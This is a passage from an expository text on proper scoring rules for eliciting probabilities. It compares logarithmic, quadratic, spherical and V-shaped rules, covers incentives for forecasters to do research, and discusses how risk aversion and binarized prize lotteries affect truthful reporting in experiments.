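The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.09 too much lowers the expected score by the same amount as reporting 0.09 too little. Under the logarithmic score, the overconfident report lowers it by nearly five times as much as the underconfident one. If the event happens, overconfidence raises the agent's score by only ln 0.99 − ln 0.90, or about 0.095. If the event doesn't happen, her score falls from ln 0.10 to ln 0.01, a loss of 2.30. The spherical score penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence in this case.

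A forecaster who reports 0 or 1 and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and her average stays there however well she forecasts afterwards. An experimenter who pays people by their scores cannot collect an infinite fine. Chambers and colleagues note that with infinite payoffs, some of the agents in their more general model may have no best report. One remedy is to accept only reports between, say, 0.01 and 0.99. The worst possible score is then −4.61, and anyone with a belief inside the range still does best to report it. But an agent who believes 0.999 will report 0.99, so the experimenter cannot distinguish her from an agent who believes 0.99.

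A bounded rule also makes it hard to distinguish small probabilities. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%. This misreport raises her expected quadratic loss by about 0.0001, less than a fiftieth of the increase from reporting 58% for an event that she thinks has a 50% chance. It raises her expected logarithmic loss by 0.036, almost three times the increase from the second misreport. The dam misreport matters far more to an insurer than the second one, because it understates the expected claims by a factor of 100.

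### Choosing between proper rules

All strictly proper rules reward honest reporting, so choosing among them requires another criterion. One argument for the quadratic score is symmetry. Savage showed that if reporting r while believing p always lowers the expected score by the same amount as reporting p while believing r, that amount must be proportional to (p − r)². Reinhard Selten gave another derivation of the quadratic score from axioms in 1998. The symmetry is attractive when nobody knows which kind of error will do more harm. But the quadratic score also penalizes reporting 6% instead of 1% no more than reporting 55% instead of 50%, which is hard to defend if the event is a disaster.

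The logarithmic score can be interpreted as the growth in the logarithm of a gambler's wealth, up to a constant. Suppose a gambler bets everything she owns on each yes-or-no event, splitting the money between the two outcomes in proportion to her reported probabilities, r for yes and 1 − r for no. The stake on the right outcome returns double and the other stake is lost. Her wealth is multiplied by 2r if the event happens and by 2 × (1 − r) if it doesn't, so the logarithm of her wealth grows by her logarithmic score plus ln 2. If she reports a probability of 1 and the event doesn't happen, she loses everything, which corresponds to the score's infinite penalty.

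Winkler argues for the logarithm on different grounds. A payoff that depends on the stated probabilities and the outcome can be used to keep an assessor honest or to evaluate her afterwards. He shows that these two uses conflict for every payoff function except the logarithmic one, and he explains that this is because the assessor and the person who uses her probabilities are in different situations.

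Every scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is local, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic score for such events, as it does for football results. For quantities, José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count, and showed that under regularity conditions this leads to the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery call the argument debatable, since meteorologists have often wanted credit for near-misses. They suggest that the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the ranked score from ordered categories to quantities, might serve as a standard. Under this score, if a forecaster puts all her probability on one value, her loss is the distance between that value and the outcome.

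When the users of a forecast are known, their confidence thresholds are the best basis for choosing a scoring rule. A health service whose thresholds lie between 5% and 20% can use a rule that puts most of its weight in that range and a little everywhere else, so that it stays strictly proper. The three standard rules suit this purpose poorly because they give thresholds of 10% and 90% the same weight.

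Rare events raise a related problem. In a town where it rains on 2% of days, someone who forecasts 2% every day has an average quadratic score of 0.98, which looks impressive but takes no skill. Winkler has argued for asymmetric rules in such cases, and the theorem of McCarthy and Savage makes them easy to construct from a convex value function with its lowest point at 2%.

Meteorologists have more often used skill scores. A skill score is the improvement in a forecaster's average score over that of a reference forecast, usually the historical frequency, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally makes a proper rule improper. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and an agent who believes rain has a 30% chance makes a single forecast. With quadratic scores, the formula divides her squared error by 0.9² = 0.81 if it rains and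 by 0.1² = 0.01 if it stays dry, so errors on dry days count 81 times as much. Her best report is about 0.5%, which gives her an expected skill score of 0.63, compared with −5.5 for an honest report.

The advantage shrinks over a long series because the agent's report has less effect on the average. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the quadratic score, it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With only a few forecasts, subtracting the reference forecast's score without dividing is safer. The subtracted score depends on the outcome but not on the agent's report, so the rule stays proper.

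## Paying for the effort to learn

All proper rules reward honest reports, but an honest forecaster may not have done any research. Suppose a company pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. Without research, she thinks the chance is 50%. Research would move her belief to 80% or 20%, with equal probability, but it takes time and effort. She will do the research only if the scoring rule pays enough for better information, and proper rules differ widely in how much they pay.

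### What a signal is worth

The value function G gives the expected score of an agent who reports her belief. Before the research the analyst expects G(0.5), and afterwards she expects G(0.8) or G(0.2). Write p for her belief before a signal, q for her belief after it and E for the average over possible signals. The gain from the signal is then

E[G(q)] − G(p).

An agent who updates her beliefs correctly cannot expect a signal to move them in a particular direction, so the average of q is p. If G were a straight line, the average of G(q) would equal G(p) and the gain would be zero. The gain therefore comes entirely from the curvature of G, which is convex for every proper rule.

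The table compares four rules, each with scores between 0 and 1. To fit that range, the logarithmic score is limited here to reports from 0.01 to 0.99 and rescaled.

| Rule | Expected score without research | Expected score with research | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, limited | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.042 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.825 | 0.118 |
| V-shaped | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.30** |

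The V-shaped rule in this example is the zero-one score, which pays 1 if the outcome the analyst called more likely happens. If the company pays up to $100, the research is worth $9 to her under the quadratic score and $30 under the V-shaped rule, so if the research costs her $20, she does it only under the V-shaped rule.

Under the quadratic score, the gain equals the variance of the new belief, here 0.3² = 0.09. Weak signals therefore add very little to her expected score. A signal that moves her belief from 0.50 to 0.51 or 0.49 is worth 0.0001 under the quadratic score and 0.01 under the V-shaped rule.

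### Why the V-shaped rule is best for one signal

Doubling every payment doubles the gain, so comparing rules requires a limit on payments. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) required every payment to lie between 0 and 1 and looked for the proper rule that gives the largest gain from a single signal. For a yes-or-no event, they proved that the best rule has a V-shaped G with its corner at the agent's prior belief.

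Interpreting proper rules as sets of bets helps explain this. A bookmaker sells contracts that pay 1 if the project succeeds, and the analyst buys those priced below her belief. Research helps her on a contract only if it can change her decision to buy. At a price of 0.5, she is indifferent without research. If she does the research, she buys half the time and expects a profit of 0.3 when she buys, so the research is worth 0.15. At a price of 0.35, she would buy without research and expect a profit of 0.15. Research raises this to 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, a gain of 0.075. At a price of 0.2 or less, she buys regardless of what she learns, so the gain is zero.

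A contract with price q changes her payment by 1 − q if the project succeeds and by q if it fails, and these add up to 1. The total change across all contracts cannot exceed 1 in either case, so the two totals add up to at most 2 and the bookmaker can offer at most two contracts. The quadratic score spreads them evenly over all prices, where each is worth 0.045 on average, for a gain of 0.09. The V-shaped rule puts both at a price of 0.5, for a gain of 0.30.

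A contract priced at the prior is the most valuable one for any signal, because an agent who is indifferent can use even slight news. The designer therefore needs to know the prior but not how informative the research will be. The largest possible gain is

E[max(q − p, 0)] / max(p, 1 − p).

If the prior is not one half, the payments for correctly predicting success and failure must be unequal. Suppose 80% of projects succeed. One V-shaped rule pays 1 for correctly predicting a failure and 0.25 for correctly predicting a success, so an uninformed analyst expects 0.2 whichever she predicts. If research would move her belief in success to 0.9 or 0.7, it would raise her expected payment by 0.0625 under this rule. The increase would be 0.01 under the quadratic score. It would be zero under the zero-one score, because she would predict success whatever the research showed.

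Li and colleagues developed their rules for peer grading, in which students mark each other's work and teachers grade the marking. A V-shaped rule gives students more credit for spotting a rare mistake than a common one. The teacher can estimate the prior from the class average, and an error of ε in that estimate lowers the gain by at most 3ε.

Without an estimate of the prior, the quadratic score is a reasonable choice. Li and colleagues showed that it gains at least c² when the best rule gains c. The analyst's signal is a worst case, because the best rule gains 0.3 and the quadratic score gains only 0.3² = 0.09. No rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic score's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best possible.

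A designer may instead want to obtain the research as cheaply as possible. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) studied this problem in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, with payments that cannot fall below zero. If the analyst's research costs her $15, a prize of $50 for a correct prediction is just enough to induce it, because research raises her expected payment from $25 to $40. No other non-negative payments can induce the research for less on average. Moving her belief from 0.5 to 0.8 can multiply the expected value of a set of payments by at most 1.6, so a gain of $15 requires an expected payment of at least $25 without research and $40 with it. The quadratic score would have to pay up to $167, and $140 on average, to induce the same research.

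### What the V-shaped rule gives up

Like the zero-one score, every V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper. The analyst earns as much by reporting 0.6 as by reporting 0.8, so the company learns only whether her belief is above or below the prior. If the company wants to invest only when the chance of success is above 70%, that may not be enough information to decide.

Mixing in a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the only best one. With 90% of the V-shaped score and 10% of the quadratic score, the gain from the research is still 0.279. But an analyst who believes 0.8 loses only 0.004 by reporting 0.6, so she has little reason to report her exact belief.

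The V-shaped rule also gives her little reason to keep researching. Suppose her probability is 0.8 and a second signal would move it to 0.9 or 0.7. The second signal cannot change which outcome she thinks more likely, so it adds nothing to her expected score under the V-shaped rule. It adds 0.01 under the quadratic score.

### Several questions, one effort

The same effort often informs several forecasts. For example, a student who reads a classmate's proof might judge it on ten criteria. Li and colleagues proved that the obvious scoring rule, which averages a separate score for each criterion, can give far weaker incentives for effort than the best rule, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of criteria.

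Suppose there are n criteria, and a proof meets each with probability one half. A student who reads the proof carefully has a 1/n chance, independently for each criterion, of learning whether the proof meets it. If she learns this, her expected V-shaped score on that criterion rises from 0.5 to 1. The teacher could either average her scores across all n criteria or let her choose, after reading, the one criterion on which she will be scored.

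| Criteria | Gain from reading, average of all scores | Gain from reading, student chooses one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

A student who finds one clear mistake earns the full score if she can choose which criterion counts, but under averaging she earns extra credit on only a small part of her grade. Li and colleagues proved that the best rule that lets the agent choose achieves at least an eighth of the largest possible gain, if the designer asks only for the agent's average estimate on each criterion. Checking one criterion at random would save the teacher work, but it gives the student the same weak incentive as averaging.

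The result assumes that the student reads either the whole proof or none of it. If she could check the criteria separately, she might check one and stop. Li and colleagues describe later work on this case by Hartline and co-authors, in which an approximately optimal rule requires correct predictions on several tasks.

### Paying for each observation

In other models the agent decides how much evidence to collect. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe a model that Robert Clemen published in 2002, in which an expert chooses the size of a sample before seeing any data. Coin flips provide a simple example. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, called its bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expert flips it n times and then forecasts one further flip. Her estimate's average squared distance from the true bias is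 1/(6(n + 2)). If she receives A times her quadratic score and each flip costs c, she does best with

n + 2 ≈ √(A / (6c)).

With A = $100 and a cost of 10 cents per flip, she flips 11 times. Raising A to $400 makes her flip 24 times, so quadrupling the payment only about doubles the number of flips.

In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) let the expert decide after each coin flip whether to flip again. They measured each rule by the average distance between her forecast and the true bias. To put the rules on one scale, they set the expected payment to 0 for an expert who never flips and to an average of 1 for one who knows the bias exactly. They did not limit individual payments.

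After n flips, one more changes her estimate with a variance of about p(1 − p)/n². The expected gain is this variance multiplied by half the curvature of G, written G″. She stops when the gain falls to the cost c, which happens after about

√(p(1 − p) × G″(p) / (2c))

flips. Her typical error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting the number of flips and averaging over all biases gives what Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index,

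∫ (x(1 − x) / G″(x))^(1/4) dx, for x from 0 to 1.

They proved that, under some technical conditions, the average error is approximately 0.95 × c^(1/4) times this index when c, the cost of a flip, is small, so a lower index means a more accurate expert. Because of the fourth root, halving the error requires payments 16 times as large.

The next table applies these formulas with a flip costing a ten-thousandth of the average payment.

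| Rule | Flips if the bias is 0.5 | Flips if the bias is 0.9 | Index | Extra payment needed to match the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 184 | 76 | 0.296 | 89% |
| Quadratic | 173 | 104 | 0.279 | 49% |
| Logarithmic | 161 | 161 | 0.260 | 13% |
| Best rule | 123 | 241 | 0.253 | – |

The average error ranges only from about 2.4 percentage points under the best rule to 2.8 under the spherical score, but the payments needed to reach the same error differ much more. For beliefs above one half, the best rule has a curvature proportional to x^(1/5) / (1 − x)^(7/5), and the other half of the curve is its mirror image. The curve bends even more sharply near 0 and 1 than the logarithmic score does. Curvature there adds little to what the designer pays, because it raises the payment only for the few coins with a still more extreme bias.

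A V-shaped rule would do badly in this model because it has no curvature away from one half. The expert would stop flipping once she was fairly sure which side the coin favoured. Neyman and colleagues' formulas are exact only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, but their simulations gave similar results at higher costs.

### When the designer does not know the signal

A teacher may not know what a student already believes or how much the student would learn from reading. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) considers a designer who knows only a set of possible signals and wants the largest gain in the worst case. The paper limits an honest agent's expected payment to between 0 and 1, which still allows large fines for particular outcomes.

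If the set contains a single signal about a yes-or-no event, the best rule is again V-shaped. With several possible signals, the best G may need several corners. Suppose reading would move some students from a prior of 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4, and others from a prior of 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8. If G has a single corner at 0.5, neither group gains from reading. If G is flat between 0.3 and 0.7 and rises in straight lines to 1 at each end, each group gains 0.167. The quadratic score, rescaled to the same limits, gives each group a gain of 0.04.

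Chen and Yu also studied agents who can keep refining their forecasts in ever smaller steps. The gain from a small step is half the curvature of G times the variance of the change in belief. If a step can have the same variance at every belief, the worst case is where G is least curved, so the best choice is the quadratic score, which has constant curvature. Coin flips move beliefs less near 0 and 1, because the variance of the change is proportional to p(1 − p). The logarithmic score has a curvature proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which exactly offsets this, and Chen and Yu proved that it is best for coin flips. The same cancellation explains why the expert in the table flips 161 times whatever the bias.

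An agent's belief can also change while she finds nothing. An analyst who searches a company's accounts for signs of fraud becomes more confident in the company with each clean page. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) showed that the scoring rule that makes her search longest need not give its strongest incentive at her prior belief, because she must still want to continue after her belief has moved. That rule may also pay something for a wrong prediction. Rewarding a single report at the end is enough to keep her searching as long as possible if any sign she finds would settle the question or if signs can point in only one direction. In some other cases, rewards that depend on when she reports can keep her searching longer.

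### A prize for coming close

When the agent forecasts a quantity instead of an event, the best payment may be a simple prize. In Wu's *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024), an agent chooses how precisely to measure an unknown quantity and then reports a single number. The designer wants the measurement to be as precise as possible, and payments must lie between 0 and 1. Wu proves that, for all the commonly used error distributions, it is optimal to pay 1 if the report falls within a fixed distance of the truth and 0 otherwise.

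Suppose an all-or-nothing prize replaces a payment that declines gradually as the error grows, and both have the same expected value at the agent's current precision. The prize pays more for small errors and less for large ones. Greater precision makes small errors more likely, so it raises her expected payment more under the prize than under the gradual payment.

Wu measures how quickly large errors become rare by the elasticity of the error distribution, defined as the percentage fall in its density when the error grows by 1%. An all-or-nothing prize is optimal for every cost of precision if and only if this elasticity never falls once it has passed 1. A normal distribution meets this condition because its elasticity is the square of the error measured in standard deviations, which always rises with the size of the error.

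The designer still has to choose the right cutoff. Suppose a temperature forecast has normal errors, and reducing their standard deviation to s degrees costs the agent 1/s of the prize. If the cutoff is below about 1.25 degrees, she makes no effort because her chance of winning is too small. A cutoff of 1.42 degrees leads her to choose a standard deviation of 2.84, and a cutoff of 4 degrees leads to 2.63. The best cutoff is 2.07 degrees, which leads to a standard deviation of 2.07 and a 68% chance of winning. Wu's formula implies that an agent with normal errors always wins at least 68% of the time under the best cutoff. If she would refuse the job at that cutoff, the designer has to raise it to make winning easier.

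### Why the best rules differ

The models disagree because they differ in how the agent learns, what limits the payments and what the designer wants.

| Model | How the agent learns | Limit on payments | Goal | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One signal, known prior | Each payment between 0 and 1 | Largest gain from the signal | V-shaped |
| Neyman and colleagues | One coin flip at a time | Average payment fixed | Smallest average error | Smooth, with most curvature near 0 and 1 |
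| Chen and Yu | One of several possible signals, or many small steps | Expected payment between 0 and 1 | Largest gain in the worst case | Straight lines with corners, quadratic or logarithmic |
| Wu | Chooses the precision of a measurement | Each payment between 0 and 1 | Highest precision | Full prize within a cutoff |

Changing the goal can reverse the shape even when everything else stays the same. Neyman and colleagues also considered a designer who cares almost entirely about the largest errors. The best curvature is then proportional to x(1 − x), which is greatest at one half and falls to zero at 0 and 1. This makes the spread of the expert's errors the same for every coin, whereas the rule that minimises the average error produces larger errors on fair coins but smaller ones on biased coins.

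The payment limit matters just as much, because Neyman and colleagues' best rule for average error has unlimited penalties, like the logarithmic score. A designer who can never charge the agent would have to restrict the reports to use it. A V-shaped rule or an all-or-nothing prize is easier to adopt. But a designer who needs an exact probability should accept a smaller gain from each signal and use a strictly proper rule with curvature at every belief she cares about.

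The arguments for these rules are mathematical, and the papers by Neyman and colleagues and by Chen and Yu add simulations. The arguments assume that the agent knows how informative her research is likely to be and correctly weighs its expected payoff against the effort it takes. People may not do this. Baldiga's subjects, for example, skipped questions that a risk-neutral agent would have answered. A teacher could test the V-shaped rule by randomly assigning students to it or to the quadratic score, with the same maximum grade, and comparing how long the two groups spend on each submission and how many mistakes they find.

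## When the score is not the agent's utility

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from an agent who wants the highest expected payment. In Liu and Saona's example, an investor asks an analyst for the probability that a project will succeed and pays her 100 times her quadratic score. If she believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it, she gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 whatever happens. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the sure 75 to the honest report.

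Less cautious analysts misreport too. Suppose the analyst's utility is the square root of her payment.

| Report | Payment if the project succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment | Sure payment she values equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.694 | 90.64 | 51.84 | 80.94 | **79.93** |
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | **81.25** | 79.49 |

This analyst prefers an honest report to the sure 75, but her best report is about 0.694. Compared with the honest report, it lowers her expected payment by 0.31 and narrows the gap between the two payments from 50 to about 39.

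Suppose the analyst lowers her report from 0.75 by one percentage point. Her payment falls by about 0.5 if the project succeeds and rises by about 1.5 if it fails. She thinks success is three times as likely as failure, so the two changes cancel on average, and she gains nothing if she is risk-neutral. If she is risk-averse, she values extra money more when the project fails, because she is then paid less, so she lowers her report. She should not lower it to 0.5, where both payments are 75 and extra money is worth the same to her whether the project succeeds or fails. Raising the report from 0.5 by one point gains her about 1 with probability 0.75 and loses her about 1 with probability 0.25. So even if she prefers a sure 75 to the payments from an honest report, she does better with a report slightly above 0.5.

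### How far the report moves

For any smooth proper rule, the best report r of an agent with belief p satisfies

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × u′(S(r, 1)) / u′(S(r, 0)),

where u′ is the extra utility from a little more money. The odds she reports are her true odds multiplied by the relative value of money in the two cases. If the likelier outcome also pays more, money is worth less there and the reported odds move towards even.

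Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* that, under a smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, a risk-averse agent with a belief between 0.5 and 1 reports a probability strictly between 0.5 and her belief. If she is more risk-averse at every level of payment, her report is closer to 0.5. She shifts beliefs below 0.5 up toward 0.5 in the same way. A risk-seeking agent instead reports a probability further from 0.5 than her belief.

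Smaller payments reduce the shading for some utility functions but not for others. With the logarithmic score and exponential utility, −e^(−αx) for a payment x, the reported odds are the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + αb), where b is the payment per point of score. If αb = 1, an agent who believes 0.9 reports 0.75, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. If b is a tenth as large, she reports 0.88. The analyst with square-root utility would still report 0.694 however small the payments were, because she judges them separately from the rest of her money. If she also counted 1,000 of other wealth, she would report 0.746.

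With three or more outcomes, risk aversion brings the ratio of any two reported probabilities closer to 1, but it does not necessarily move each probability towards an equal share. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, with αb = 1, an agent who believes 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 reports about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, so the first probability moves from below one third to above it.

Compression can mislead someone who treats the reports as the agent's beliefs. Suppose a project can succeed fully, succeed partly or fail, and a company profits equally from either kind of success. If the same agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30 for project A, she reports a 37% chance of failure. If she thinks the three outcomes are equally likely for project B, she reports 33%, so the company chooses B although she believes A is less likely to fail. Asking only whether each project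 will fail would avoid this reversal, because with two outcomes she always reports a higher chance of failure for the project she thinks is more likely to fail.

### Payments that undo the utility function

A designer who knows the agent's utility function u can pay u⁻¹(S), the amount of money whose utility equals the score S. The agent's expected utility is then her expected score, so any strictly proper S makes honest reporting her best choice. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, credits the method to a 1969 paper by Winkler.

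For square-root utility, the designer squares the quadratic score. The analyst who believes 0.75 then gets 87.89 or 19.14 for reporting honestly, depending on the outcome, and a sure 56.25 for reporting 0.5. The payments must be more unequal to offset her dislike of unequal payments. The same method turns the logarithmic score into the linear score when utility is logarithmic, because a payment of r has utility ln r. The linear score is therefore proper for an agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth, although it makes a risk-neutral agent report 0 or 1.

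Adjusting for the wrong utility function can do more harm than not adjusting at all. If a risk-neutral analyst receives the squared quadratic score, her best report is 3p − 1 for beliefs between one third and two thirds, 0 below that range, and 1 above it. At a belief of 0.75 she reports that success is certain, whereas the analyst with square-root utility would report 0.694 under the ordinary quadratic score. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller add that measurements of risk aversion are noisy and that a person's risk aversion can change with their emotional state.

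### Chances of winning a prize

With the binarized scoring rule, the experimenter doesn't need to know the agent's utility function. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) offer the agent a fixed prize and let her report determine her chance of winning it. With the quadratic score, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error of her report is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning therefore equals her quadratic score. For example, if she reports 0.7 and the event happens, her squared error is 0.09, so she wins with probability 0.91.

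Let V be the prize and P her overall chance of winning, which is her expected score. Her expected utility is

P × u(V) + (1 − P) × u(0) = u(0) + P × (u(V) − u(0)).

When a proper scoring rule sets an agent's probability P of winning a fixed prize, and she prefers winning to losing, her expected utility rises linearly with P. She therefore maximises her expected score and reports her true belief. All increasing utility functions lead to the same report, because curvature describes how the utility of a middle amount compares with that of the extremes, and here there is no middle amount.

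The method works with other scores too. If the experimenter awards the prize when the distance between a guess and the outcome is below a random limit, the best guess is the median, provided the distance can never exceed the largest possible limit. The method also works for agents who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they always prefer a higher overall chance of the prize. But the score has to fit between 0 and 1, so an experimenter who uses the logarithmic score has to limit the reports agents can make.

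Earlier experiments had given some reason to doubt that the method would work in practice. They had paid people in lottery tickets to make them behave as if risk-neutral, and Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found in 1999 that money did this better. Hossain and Okui therefore tested their binarized rule against the quadratic score with 153 students in Japan. Each student knew how many of an urn's 100 balls were red, blue and black, and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour. Reports were closer to the true chance under the binarized rule. Each student used both rules, but Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when each person used only one.

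### Whether knowing the incentives helps

Many people can still misreport their beliefs under a rule that does better than the quadratic score. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked whether the binarized rule's incentives themselves lead people to report truthfully. If they do, people who know the incentives should report more honestly than people who don't.

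In one experiment, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability, between 20% and 80%, that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one. They then reported that probability for a chance of winning $8. Because they knew the correct answer, any other report counted as false. Each group had about 60 students and completed ten rounds. All groups read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of the prize, but the groups differed in what else they saw.

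| Information about the chances of winning | False reports when the true chance was 50% | False reports at other chances |
|---|---|---|
| Shown for every possible report | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Shown, with a calculator for the overall chance | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Not shown | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback after each round, rounds 1 and 2 | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Feedback after each round, rounds 9 and 10 | 25.5% | 40.6% |

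Information about the chances of winning more than doubled the share of false reports when the true chance was not 50%. In the group that saw this information from the start, 54% of these false reports were between the true chance and 50%, while 33% were between the true chance and the nearer extreme. The students' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

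The size of the incentives helps explain this. The next table shows what a student faces when the chance of red is 80%.

| Report | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | **84%** |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue by 15 points. Someone who looks at the red and blue columns without combining them may find the lower report attractive. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. The calculator combined the two columns for the students and stopped their reports from leaning towards 50%, but false reports remained common.

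Danz and colleagues gave another group the lotteries without asking for a probability. These students knew the chance of each colour and chose a pair of winning chances like those in the table. A large majority failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and their choices again leaned towards the centre. The incentives therefore cause at least part of the problem. The feedback group fits this account less well, because by the last two rounds its false reports were more often towards the nearer extreme than towards the centre.

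The bias can change the conclusion of a study. Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found in 2007 that men enter competitions more often than women, partly because men are more overconfident. Danz and colleagues repeated that experiment with the binarized rule. The original results held when subjects did not see the numerical incentives. When subjects saw them, men still competed more, but the gap in reported confidence disappeared, and reported confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

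Later work has mostly supported this caution. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, although a reanalysis cannot show whether other groups would share it. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another complex method with simply asking people online, without paying them for accuracy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, reports that the theoretical advantages of the complex methods did not always produce better data.

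When experimenters use the binarized rule, the evidence favours telling people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning and providing the numbers only on request. One of the 60 students in the group that did not see the numbers asked for them. But people then report honestly because they trust the experimenter's advice or have no reason to lie, so their honesty is poor evidence that the incentives work. They might stop reporting honestly if they learned the numbers from experience, as the feedback group did.

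### Correcting the reports afterwards

In 2009, Offerman, Sonnemans, van de Kuilen and Wakker proposed another remedy, which keeps the ordinary quadratic score and corrects the reports afterwards. The experimenter first asks each person to report on events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, and records how her reports differ from those probabilities. If she reports 0.694 for an event with a known probability of 0.75, the experimenter later interprets her report of 0.694 about an election as a belief of 0.75.

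This allows each person to have her own pattern of misreporting, which need not come from expected utility but must be the same for urns and elections. Hossain and Okui object that utility may depend on the context and that the first step takes time. The correction can also magnify careless errors. For the agent with exponential utility and αb = 1, reports near 0.5 change only half as much as beliefs, so an error of one percentage point in the report becomes an error of two points in the corrected belief.

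A designer who needs only the average belief of a large group doesn't have to know any individual's risk attitude. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show how to estimate the average from the distribution of risk attitudes in the population. For each report, the designer works out the belief that would produce it at each level of risk aversion, then averages these beliefs, weighting each by how common that level is. If everyone reports optimally, the estimate approaches the true average belief as the group grows.

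Correction can also help with agents who weigh probabilities unevenly. In rank-dependent theories, an alternative to expected utility, people multiply utilities by decision weights, which typically exaggerate small probabilities and understate large ones. Carvalho proves that payments adjusted for such an agent's utility function make her report her decision weights instead of her beliefs. With weights that fit earlier experiments, an agent who assigns an event a probability of 0.8 reports 0.607 if all scores are positive and 0.743 if all are negative. A designer who has measured the weights can recover her belief from her report.

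### A rule for every degree of risk aversion

Liu and Saona prove that, for a yes-or-no event and exponential utility, only two kinds of scoring rule make honest reporting optimal without random prizes, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. One pays the same for every report, so it gives no incentive. The other is the zero-one score, up to scale and shift. Both kinds allow some freedom in the payments for reports of exactly 0 or 1.

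The proof begins with extremely risk-averse agents, who care almost entirely about the lowest payment they might receive. They report honestly only if every report between 0 and 1 has the same lowest payment. If two reports both give that payment when the event happens but pay different amounts when it doesn't, every agent prefers the one that pays more, so the amounts must be equal. The rule can therefore offer at most two different pairs of payments. Extremely risk-averse agents switch between the pairs at a belief of one half, and everyone else switches there too only if the two higher payments are equal.

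Like the binarized rule, the zero-one score has only two possible payments, so the curvature of the agent's utility function doesn't affect its choice. But an experimenter who wants an exact probability from people with unknown attitudes to risk has to use something like random prizes, despite the difficulties that Danz and colleagues found.

### Research by a risk-averse agent

Liu and Saona also ask which rule gives a risk-averse agent the strongest incentive to do research. They use Li and colleagues' setting, with one signal, a known prior and payments between 0 and 1, and assume the designer also knows the agent's degree of risk aversion, θ. For a yes-or-no event, the best rule is again V-shaped once each payment s is converted to utility, −e^(−θs). Its payments depend only on the prior and θ, not on how informative the research is.

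If the prior is one half, the zero-one score is the best rule for every θ. At other priors, rules that would motivate a risk-neutral agent equally can motivate a risk-averse agent differently. The table compares two V-shaped rules for the earlier case, in which 80% of projects succeed and research would move the agent's belief to 0.9 or 0.7. It assumes that she values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 0.415, which corresponds to θ = ln 2. Both rules are adjusted for her utility.

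| Rule | Report above 80%: success / failure | Report below 80%: success / failure | Most she would pay for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.193 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.051 |
| B | 1 / 0 | 0.678 / 1 | **0.077** |

For a risk-neutral agent, the corresponding rules differ only by a bonus of 0.75 whenever the project succeeds. The bonus cannot affect her choices, and she would pay up to 0.0625 for research under either rule. For a risk-averse agent, the bonus changes the risk she already bears, and therefore how much research is worth to her. Rule B is best for her.

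More risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the incentive to do research. Under the zero-one score, with a prior of one half and research that moves the belief to 0.75 or 0.25, a risk-neutral agent would pay up to 0.25 for the research. With risk aversion θ = ln 2, she would pay up to 0.263, because the research makes her payment less uncertain as well as higher on average. With θ = 10, she would pay only about 0.07, because she cares mostly about the worst case, and she may still get nothing after doing the research.

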